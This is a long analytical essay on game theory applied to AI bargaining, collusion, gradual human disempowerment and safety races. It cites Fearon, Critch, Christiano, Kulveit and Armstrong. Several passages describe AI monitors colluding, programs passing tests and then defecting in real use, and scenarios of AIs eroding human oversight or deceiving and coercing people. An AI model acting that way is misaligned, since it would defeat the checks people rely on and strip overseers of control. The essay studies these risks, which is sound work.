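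Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, want the same resource, worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 20. Fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B, so any split that gives A more than 40 and less than 80 is better for both than fighting. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *a* and *b*, both sides prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. Such a split always exists if fighting is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling.

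Fearon found three reasons rational parties might still fight. The first is private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent. If A and B both feel certain of victory, each expects 80 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon argued that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so one of them must know something the other does not. They could share what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

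Commitment problems are the second explanation. Suppose that A's chance of winning will fall from 60 percent to 10 percent next year. B could then expect 70 from fighting, so it would not let A keep more than 30. A can expect 40 from fighting today. To prevent that, B would have to promise A a lasting share of more than 40 (ignoring what A would receive in the meantime), but B would gain by breaking that promise next year.

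Finally, the prize may be impossible to divide. Fearon thought this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families.

Readable code could help with both information and commitment. If A can read B's program, it can see what B would accept and whether B will keep its word. But B may have hidden weapons that do not appear in its program, and it might refuse to reveal a weakness that A could exploit. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proved that, under some assumptions, players can reach efficient outcomes by using programs that disclose private information only on certain conditions.

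### Commitment races and simulated conflict

Visible commitments can also cause fights. Suppose A's program rejects any share below 75. If B reads this before choosing its own program, its best response is to accept 25, since it expects only 20 from fighting. But if B commits first to a program that rejects anything below 55, A should settle for 45. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand. If both commit before seeing the other's program, their demands add up to 130 and they fight. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, named this problem the commitment race in 2019.

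Tennenholtz's theorem does not rule out a fight between A and B. The 75–25 and 45–55 splits can both be program equilibria, but A has submitted its program from one equilibrium and B its program from the other. The two programs can tell that they are about to fight by reading each other's code, but this does not help them avoid it.

One proposal is to simulate the fight. A and B feed their true strengths into a simulation that both trust, and accept the result. The expected payoffs are 60 for A and 40 for B, instead of 40 and 20, because they avoid the losses from a real fight.

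If the winner of a simulated fight takes the whole prize, the loser gets nothing but could still expect 40 (if it is A) or 20 (if it is B) from a real fight, so only a binding commitment would stop it from starting one. If the parties use the simulation only to estimate the odds and then divide the prize 60–40, each gets more than it could expect from fighting. But even this requires accurate inputs, which the parties may be reluctant to provide. For example, if A's 60 percent chance of winning depends on a surprise attack, disclosing the plan would ruin it.

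### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal, the extra goal meant to attract threats, reduces the damage when a threat is carried out. For example, an AI agent might manage a firm's archive, and Alice might threaten to delete the archive unless the firm pays her. The firm has designed the agent to treat the loss of a worthless file as equally bad. If Alice threatens the file instead, the agent pays just as often as before, so she loses nothing by switching. But if the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the firm loses only the worthless file.

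*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) lists some advantages of surrogate goals over a policy of never giving in to threats. The surrogate goal does not harm Alice, and nobody has to work out who is in the stronger bargaining position. If Alice ignores the surrogate, perhaps out of incompetence, and threatens the archive anyway, the agent should respond just as it would have without the surrogate.

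Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which must leave no party worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) presents another kind, called "renegotiation". Each side adds a clause to the program it would otherwise have used. If the original programs would have failed to agree and both sides have included the clause, it replaces that outcome with one they both prefer. In the example, the demands for 75 and 55 are still incompatible, but the parties get the 60–40 split instead of a war.

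This is safe only if the original programs stay the same. Suppose B would have accepted 25 because it would get only 20 from a fight. Once B can count on 40 if talks break down, it does better to refuse A's demand, and A gets 60 instead of 75. A might therefore reject the clause. A less generous clause, which left A with 41 and B with 21 after a breakdown, would avoid the problem, since B would still prefer 25. But it would waste most of what the parties could have saved by not fighting.

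### Partly readable agents

Complete access to another party's code is an extreme assumption. A company may let outsiders query a model without showing them how it works inside. In Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), each program receives only a number that measures how similar the two programs are, and chooses its move based on that number. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives each program probabilities for which program it is facing.

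They proved that transparency only helps if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Then the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. For example, if A only sees how B's program behaves on a set of test cases, B can submit one that passes them all and defects in real use. Testing can prevent this only if the program can't tell tests from real use.

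Duclaux and colleagues also ran Prisoner's Dilemmas among eight programs. They varied transparency, the fraction of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a program could remove, from 0 to 1. They also varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. When programs required 80 percent confidence, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at a transparency of 0.48 but not at 0.47. At 50 percent confidence, the threshold was 0.14 if the signal compared the programs' behaviour and 0.07 if it compared their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

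The researchers also used replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies spread through a population if they earn more than average, and agents need no foresight. Every simulated population ended up cooperating above the threshold, and none did below it. The exact numbers mean little for real AI systems, because the experiment used eight short programs and its neat thresholds depend on how one treats an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. But the results show that cooperation of this kind does not require perfect transparency, or agents that work out the best strategy in advance.

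### Institutions as programs

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies open-source games to institutions, which can read each other's rules much as programs can read each other's code. It compares a trusting institution, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, with a suspicious one, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate.

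Two trusting institutions that can search for long enough will defect against each other, while two suspicious ones will cooperate, even though the trusting policy sounds nicer. The reason is again Löb's theorem. A trusting institution acts on proofs of defection, so the self-fulfilling prediction is that both will defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics about the suspicious pair, about 95 percent expected the search for a proof of cooperation to fail. Critch and colleagues also suspected that when a suspicious institution meets a trusting one, the suspicious one will defect and the trusting one will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this for the formal system they use.

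Critch and colleagues suggest how two real institutions might use the result. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel, and record that each institution is disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will. Both then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement works without adding penalties, because everyone can read it and see that the prediction will come true. The practical advice is that an institution about to open itself to inspection should first switch from the trusting policy to the suspicious one.

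For this purpose, an institution's source code has to describe how the institution will behave. Institutional drift makes that description inaccurate, because conduct changes while the rules stay the same. Inspecting culture and staff as well as rules would catch some of this drift, but only up to the day of the inspection, so a signed prediction based on last year's records could be wrong.

### What the results hold fixed

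The table sets out what each result takes as given.

| Result | Players | Goals | Game | What the players must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Any fixed number | Fixed payoffs | One move | Whether the programs' texts match |
| Barasz and colleagues; Critch | Two | Fixed payoffs | One move | A proof of what the other program will do |
| Oesterheld | Two | Fixed payoffs | One move | What the other program does when run |
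| Fearon | Two states, each acting as one | Fixed | One prize, with a true chance of winning it | Strength and promises, which they often cannot check |
| Simulated conflict | Two | Fixed | One prize | The simulation and its inputs |
| Surrogate goals | A threatener and a target | The target's real goals, plus one extra | One threat | That the extra goal is genuine |
| Renegotiation | Two | Fixed | The original bargaining, unchanged | That the other program contains the clause |
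| Critch and colleagues | Two institutions | Fixed payoffs | One move | Rules, culture and personnel |
| Duclaux and colleagues | Pairs from a set of eight programs | Fixed payoffs | One move | Partial evidence of which program the other is |

Researchers have relaxed the assumption in the last column the most, and Tennenholtz had already relaxed the one about the number of players. But in all of these results, the players' goals stay fixed during play and nobody joins or leaves. The critics are right about this work on those two points, however many agents there are.

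### A perfect bargain at the public's expense

Duclaux and colleagues call the cooperation in their experiments collusion because they have in mind AI systems that developers assign to check one another. If those systems cooperate instead, the people who rely on the checks lose. The mathematics is the same as in the hopeful reading of open-source games, but a Pareto-efficient outcome is efficient only for the players in the model, and the people who rely on the checks are not among them.

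The example of the loan firms can illustrate this if we change the payoffs. Suppose that AI systems run both firms and that careless lending mostly harms borrowers. Reviewers cost money, but a firm that keeps them while its rival drops them can advertise this and win customers. The table gives the payoffs to Firm A, Firm B and the public, in that order, though the public makes no move.

| | Firm B keeps reviewers | Firm B drops reviewers |
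|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps reviewers** | 3, 3, 0 | 5, 1, −3 |
| **Firm A drops reviewers** | 1, 5, −3 | 4, 4, −6 |

If the firms cannot make binding commitments, each does better to keep its reviewers, whatever the other does. Competition therefore protects the public, but the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since both would prefer the 4 they would get if both dropped their reviewers to the 3 they get when both keep them. Suppose the two AI systems can read each other's programs, and each submits a program that drops the reviewers if the other program is identical and keeps them otherwise. Both firms then drop their reviewers. Neither can gain by changing its program, because the other would keep its reviewers and the firm that switched would get at most 3.

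For the firms, this bargain is efficient and leaves both better off than before. Nobody made a threat, and the negotiations did not break down. The firms gain a total of 2, while the public loses 6.

Something similar can happen when sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, an example given in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on conditional commitments. These promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others charge. That is efficient for the sellers, but their customers pay more. Fearon's model also leaves people out. He set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, although he thought such cases very important in practice. A settlement between two such leaders could be efficient for them but terrible for everyone they rule.

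A modeller can add the public as a third player, so this is not a limit of game theory as such. Once the public's losses count, dropping the reviewers no longer benefits everyone. But keeping them is not a Pareto improvement over dropping them either, because the firms would be worse off. If the public could negotiate, it would pay up to 6 to keep the reviewers, and the firms would accept anything over 2. A payment of 3, divided equally, would give each firm 4.5 and leave the public at −3, which is better for all three than dropping the reviewers. Whether the public should have to pay for protection it used to get for free is a question about rights that can't be settled on grounds of efficiency.

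The public would also need some way to take part. Borrowers would have to know about the bargain, organise themselves and have something the firms want. Better bargaining between the AI systems gives them none of this, and in the example it harms them. This bears out Critch's worry that machines might cooperate with each other and exclude people.

The example covers one bargain, but the firms could make the same kind of bargain about outside audits the next year and about customers' appeals the year after. Each bargain could be efficient for the firms, and together they would gradually remove human oversight. Game theory can describe each bargain if someone specifies the new game and how much power the public still has to object.

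## Scenarios in which no single agent is to blame

A long series of such bargains could leave people with no control over an economy that looks healthy in the statistics. Critch's Production Web is a story about how this might happen. Because it is fiction, it can show only that the outcome is conceivable. This is still useful because anyone who thinks a catastrophe needs a villain or a rogue machine has to say which step could not happen. But each detail that makes the story more vivid also makes it less probable, because all the details would have to come true together.

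### The Production Web

Critch tells four versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the first, technology companies sell management software that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers take longer to close deals and fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. Highly automated firms in construction, utilities, raw materials and robotic manufacturing trade increasingly with each other, until they need no suppliers outside their network. One of them develops engineering software that also improves the management software. Within a few years, most firms in the network have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement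 packages.

Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Goods stay cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that something has gone badly wrong, they depend on the firms' facilities for their basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms, which no longer have to keep people happy, gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

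In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks and governments adapt. Some banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers, and governments demand regular reports on how the firms' spending will benefit society. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Citizens ask officials to shut the network down, but officials can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

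The fourth version moves much faster. A company gives away bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build autonomous organisations that arrange business deals for a commission. These organisations secretly run news sites, give away houses and cars, and send armed drones to pressure heads of state to give up their nuclear weapons. Three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting one another. The AIs bargain successfully, but people die because of what each organisation does inside its own sector.

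Critch varies the order of automation, the behaviour of banks and the speed of events across four stories, and people lose control in all of them. He infers that the outcome depends less on who does what than on the competitive pressure to produce that the stories share. But he wrote all four endings, so their agreement is not evidence that real economies would converge in the same way. The fourth story is also a weak example of a disaster without culprits, since its organisations deceive the public and threaten politicians.

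### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

Critch's example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. To get one member to eat elsewhere, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's. Critch suspects that some risks from AI are similar, and that changing the structure of society might be easier than changing one company or one AI system.

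Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects deviations. In the Production Web, a firm that brought back its human managers would negotiate more slowly and lose business to automated rivals. The share of trade under human management would then fall back to its earlier level. Nobody needs to want this result, and Critch warns against treating the process itself as an agent. Control loops can also protect people. One example he considers worth copying is high-reliability organisations, which social scientists study because they run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents.

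Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who advised Critch on the idea, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. In his view, facts about a whole market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions and what role regulation plays, explain a failure better than the choices of particular firms.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had already worked out how explanations of this kind could be valid. In *Structural explanation in social theory*, Pettit and Jackson (1992) argued that a structure such as a market can explain an outcome by "programming" for it, even though the market does nothing beyond what the people and machines in it do. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit defines a higher-level property as programming for an effect if the lower-level events that actually make up the property cause the effect, and any other events that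 could have made it up would have done so too.

Suppose a hundred lenders compete fiercely on cost. One of them drops its human reviewers, and the others copy it. If that lender had held back, another would have gone first, and the reviewers would have disappeared anyway. Fierce competition therefore ensured that they would disappear. An explanation that mentions only competition leaves out which lender went first, but we can learn from it that the outcome didn't depend on that.

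According to Pettit, a property makes a difference to an effect only if it programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. Critch's stories vary the firms and the order of events but never remove the competition, so they bear only on whether competition programs for the outcome. Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, which works only if competition also makes a difference. But a monopolist might replace its managers simply because software is cheaper, in which case people could lose control with or without competition.

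The phrase "any other events" also makes the claim very strong. An economy run by AI executives who are completely loyal to their owners could be just as competitive as the one Critch describes. If the owners would stay in control of that economy, competition alone does not program for the loss of control. Critch could make the weaker claim that competition makes the outcome likely under most arrangements, but he would still need to say which arrangements are exceptions.

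According to *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2* (2003), Pettit and Jackson argued that structural explanations and those based on individual choice are both legitimate and provide different information. Critch takes a similar view, comparing the two kinds of explanation to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body. Pettit and Jackson's account of structure remains controversial. *Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) draws on the history of quantitative sociology to argue that both this account and the rival view, that structures are constraints on individuals, are inadequate.

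### What would a loyal chief executive do?

The exception of loyal AI executives dominated the comments under Critch's post. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought that the AIs in the stories had failed in the ordinary way, by not serving their owners' goals. Kosoy could see that a world with several AIs might need extra research into problems such as wasteful interactions between AIs that serve different people, or safe AIs having to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But the stories did not seem to Kosoy to be about either problem. Critch asked for an example of a single decision that showed an AI was badly misaligned.

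Christiano asked at what point an AI chief executive would use the firm's resources against its shareholders' interests, since a loyal one would also automate the firm, join the network and produce as efficiently as possible. He argued that competition might explain why firms invest so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. A loyal executive could warn the board of what was coming, and if oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for the shareholders as it did to secure electricity for the factories.

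Critch replied that by then the board would have told the executive to act faster. At first, the two meet regularly so that the board can correct the executive's decisions. The board then realises that these meetings are slowing the company down and asks for fewer. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead, giving up oversight that protects it. The boards of competing companies all wish the others would stop doing this, but none of them manages to arrange it.

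He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, because small imperfections can compound. If each of a million steps preserved 99.99 percent of what the owners wanted, practically nothing would be left at the end (0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors as they accumulate. Regular meetings with the boards would correct them, so the argument depends on the boards giving up those meetings.

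Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an executive that keeps the board happy while drifting ever further from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment, and he thought preventing this is what alignment research is for. He thought the stories were dangerous exactly to the extent that their AIs were misaligned. One reader suggested that the disagreement was about how much effort the meetings would take. On this view, the executive was only slightly misaligned to begin with if a few people could correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description was more accurate if correcting it took much of the effort that had gone into training it.

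They also disagreed about how strong the pressure would be. Christiano supposed that everyone else saves 99 percent of their income while he saves 95 percent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Looking after people therefore seems to cost too little to put anyone out of business, especially since the loss is only about 31 percent if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved.

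Critch thought the danger came from a subculture that cares only about efficiency, rather than from savings. Such a subculture might grow up within a culture that values human life. Rival cultures would invest in it or copy it to keep up, and each change would be too small to alarm their leaders. Christiano asked why this subculture would win against people who cared about human welfare but also invested for the future. If the reason was that efficiency-minded firms in different countries would help each other, he did not see why they would. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch answered that firms could still make deals that benefited both sides, which is true but doesn't explain why such deals would favour the subculture.

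Carl Shulman, who had described races between states in 2011, doubted that governments would let this scenario play out. He argued that a handful of powers could force a slowdown, and that they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much less than human extinction. Loyal and very capable AI advisers would also warn leaders that they were about to die. Critch nevertheless estimated a chance of at least 10 percent that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates, and the scenarios provide no way to check them.

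Another commenter tried to describe a version of Critch's flash war with loyal but incompetent AIs. Leaders delegate military decisions to the AIs, partly because they do well at other tasks, and the AIs sincerely recommend automatic retaliation. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to receive such authority should also be able to forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure that leaders would judge this correctly, and pointed out that leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

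Christiano and Shulman make the stronger argument about extinction. An executive that lets its owners suffocate is not loyal in any useful sense. But Critch has a plausible account of how owners might end up with such an executive. Shulman partly agreed with it, writing that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. On this view, the catastrophe requires both misalignment and competition.

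### The same failure as a game

Christiano complained that Critch took the outcome for granted instead of presenting it as a serious bargaining failure among the machines. Critch agreed that it was a bargaining failure if everyone ended up in a system they all thought was bad. He had expected readers to see this, but wished he had used the term more often.

This concession makes it hard to use the Production Web as proof that structural failures lie outside game theory. The boards are in the same position as the two loan firms in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with meetings in place of reviewers. As Pettit and Jackson would expect, their dilemma can be both structural, meaning that a new board would face the same choice, and a bargaining failure, meaning that a better agreement was available.

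It is less clear that a better agreement was available. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, as one reason the boards might not reach one. If they could not legally agree to slow down, the legislators who set the rules are as responsible for the failure as the boards. Gilbert, however, thinks preventing such failures might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms. Governments might therefore have to allow some agreements between these firms while doing more to limit their power.

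Critch also says that the machines would succeed at some bargains and fail at others, and that they would find it easier to agree on simple aims, such as increasing production, than on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. A model that gives each player a single number for each outcome can represent this result, but not explain why simple aims are easier to agree on.

A reader suggested a more formal example, in which each AI's goal is 90 percent human values and 10 percent control of resources. The only equilibrium is for the AIs to compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable. Whether AIs this close to aligned would compete that way depends on how many of them there are. Suppose that ruthless competition by all *n* AIs would do total damage *D* to human values, and that each AI causes an equal share, *D*/*n*. If an AI gains control worth *g* by joining in, it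 will join when 0.1*g* is greater than 0.9*D*/*n*, which means *g* is greater than 9*D*/*n*.

If *D* is 100 and there are two AIs, each must gain more than 450 for joining in to be worthwhile. If there are a hundred AIs, a gain of just over 9 is enough. These are ordinary maximizers with fixed goals, so adding more of them does sometimes change what happens. The reader who proposed the example doubted that it was realistic, because AIs that were bad at bargaining should also be bad at acquiring resources.

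Loyalty to shareholders raises a similar problem. Another reader pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. Each company may treat the damage as other people's problem, even if those people include its own shareholders. An AI would do the same if it faithfully pursued the share price, but not if it cared about everything its shareholders cared about.

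Critch concluded that another researcher would do more good by working on bargaining and shared governance than by working on alignment. Kosoy and others answered that if the AIs were aligned, people could ask them to design methods of cooperation. That would depend on timing, because boards might give up their meetings before AIs could negotiate well enough to arrange a general slowdown. Shulman also expected the most important coordination problems to come earlier, among the humans developing AI.

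### Why institutions serve people at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. They argue that voting, boycotts and other deliberate efforts are only part of the answer. These systems also depend on people to work, buy, fight and pass on ideas, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing to take part. AI could remove this dependence, whose importance is easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

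People mostly earn their money by working, and firms make what people with money want to buy. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century. If AI does the work, workers lose that income unless someone redistributes it. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people less competitive even before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

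Ideas have also depended on people. A belief that killed or impoverished everyone who held it would eventually die out. If AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit disappears. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the data used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

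States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think that governments relying on AI profits might become less responsive too. The comparison is real evidence, unlike the details of a story, but oil revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Unlike oil, AI could also replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an unjust order.

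Elections and parliaments might continue. Ministers would still sign laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. This institutional drift could happen even if every AI followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. Tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both politicians and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Attempts to repair the damage can also backfire. For example, a state might tax AI firms and pay every citizen an income. People could buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. If they asked the same government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read and believed. Both measures would make citizens rely more on the state while they were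 losing influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on the AIs forming a plan or bargaining badly. Its weakness is that it shows the direction of several pressures without measuring their strength. Economies, cultures and states could also support each other in keeping people in charge, and they don't show that the harmful feedback would be stronger.

### Whether everyone would lose

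*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply, argues that the most convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. The post applies Christiano's question to the whole economy. People own companies and machines, so if wages disappear, income will go to the owners, who are still human. AIs might earn wages too, but competition could push these down to the cost of running the AIs, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the excess.

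The post makes a similar argument about politics. A few dozen people in the leading states and companies may be enough to prevent the loss of all human control. They would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The author guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

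Kulveit responded that ownership rests on the state's willingness to enforce it. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can earn more money, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit also doubted that a formal position guarantees real power, since British customs officers still collect revenue in the king's name but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another reader objected that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

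They then disagreed about whom a government's AIs would obey. Kulveit argued that if the AIs served the state as an institution, its leaders would end up approving decisions they had not really made, and that if the AIs served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. The post's author asked why leaders would not notice the first problem and change the AIs' instructions. Kulveit thinks that large organisations already shape the people nominally in charge of them, so those people may not be free to make the change.

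Another co-author thought that leaders might see the danger and accept it. A ruler might happily take a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do what it liked with the country afterward. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Even if all the leaders wanted to stop, they might disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. This is a bargaining problem at a crucial point in a scenario that is supposed to illustrate structural risk.

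The post's author also makes the best case for the opposing view and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, countries fail to cooperate because their AIs cannot verify each other. Verification, and therefore program equilibrium, would require one country's AI to inspect the other's code and training data, but neither government will allow this for fear that the inspector will pass secrets home. Meanwhile, people come to believe that AIs deserve to inherit the world, and prefer AIs that flatter them to ones that warn them. The author still considers changes on this scale unlikely.

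One suggested remedy is to give everyone a loyal AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, argues that companies and states would have AIs too, and could afford better ones. At present, a company's thinking happens in human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit it. A person with a cheap AI might have no chance against a company with an expensive one. Company AIs could also coordinate more easily, because they would share a purpose. In the comments, a reader asked why companies would end up doing things that were catastrophic for their shareholders. Christiano had asked Critch the same question in 2021.

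The critics make a strong case about the last few people in power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that markets and cultural change could take power from most people without anyone deliberately seizing it. That would be a structural failure even if a small group of humans remained in charge.

The post also argues that much of the work on this problem can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's power to respond would shrink in that time. Waiting is sound only if people's understanding grows faster than their power to respond shrinks, and neither side has measured either rate.

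### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out the most likely reaction to them, conflict. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues, among others, of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. In his reading, all their feedback loops make the danger worse, while people mostly look on.

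Jedlička has historical reasons to expect more opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines two hostile camps: people whose living depends on the AI industry, and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He also expects countries to diverge, so a single worldwide decline seems unlikely to him. The European Union's stronger tradition of social protection, for example, might soften the shock of job losses.

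His "social singularity" is a sudden social upheaval set off by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists. A rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. A prediction of disempowerment could also change what people do, but in a way that might prevent the disempowerment. This makes scenarios even harder to test, because if the Production Web never appears, Critch may have been wrong, or people may have taken his warning seriously.

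Jedlička exaggerates when he says that the feedback in these scenarios is only harmful. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protests, strikes, regulation and the threat of revolution, and argue that AI would weaken them. Resistance also does not always work. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government that crushes a revolt may come out stronger. He also accepts that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

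His criticism does identify an omission in the boards' dilemma. The two camps he describes would form only after the story begins, in response to what the firms did. Their chances of success would depend partly on when they formed. In 2023, American screenwriters could strike for rules on AI because studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a movement that formed after employers and governments had stopped needing people would have much less to bargain with.

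## Models of competition that wears down oversight

Critch and Christiano could not settle how strong competitive pressure would be, partly because the Production Web is a story that doesn't quantify it. Researchers have been building mathematical models of this pressure since at least 2013. Most describe developers racing to build an AI, and a few describe firms that use one. The models don't require threats or readable code, and some don't require foresight.

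### Speed against safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues imagine *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

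Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

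With *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which creates a 60 percent chance of disaster. Each of the five has a one in five chance of winning, the same as if they all chose 1, but its expected payoff is 0.08 instead of 0.2. Halving the enmity would reduce the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

The table gives the risk of disaster for the same values of *μ* and enmity when teams know more.

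| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk in this model, but they can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

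### What rivals can see

Information raises the danger in this model because teams can use it to work out when cutting corners would benefit them. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to lower its safety until competing is not worthwhile for the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a leader who is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

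This result is consistent with the work on open-source games because the two concern different information. A program that reads its opponent's code can determine how the opponent will respond, and can cooperate only if the opponent does too. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn only how strong their rivals are. They can't make their precautions depend on a rival's precautions, so knowing more doesn't help them strike a bargain.

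Even the result about capability does not hold in general. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied two states and dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model a lead only improves the odds of winning, and a race is decisive if a small lead improves them a lot. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In all others, public information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability.

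Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is likely to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which might describe successive generations of AI models. As an example of ignorance making a race worse, they cite Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Ten firms and a single round

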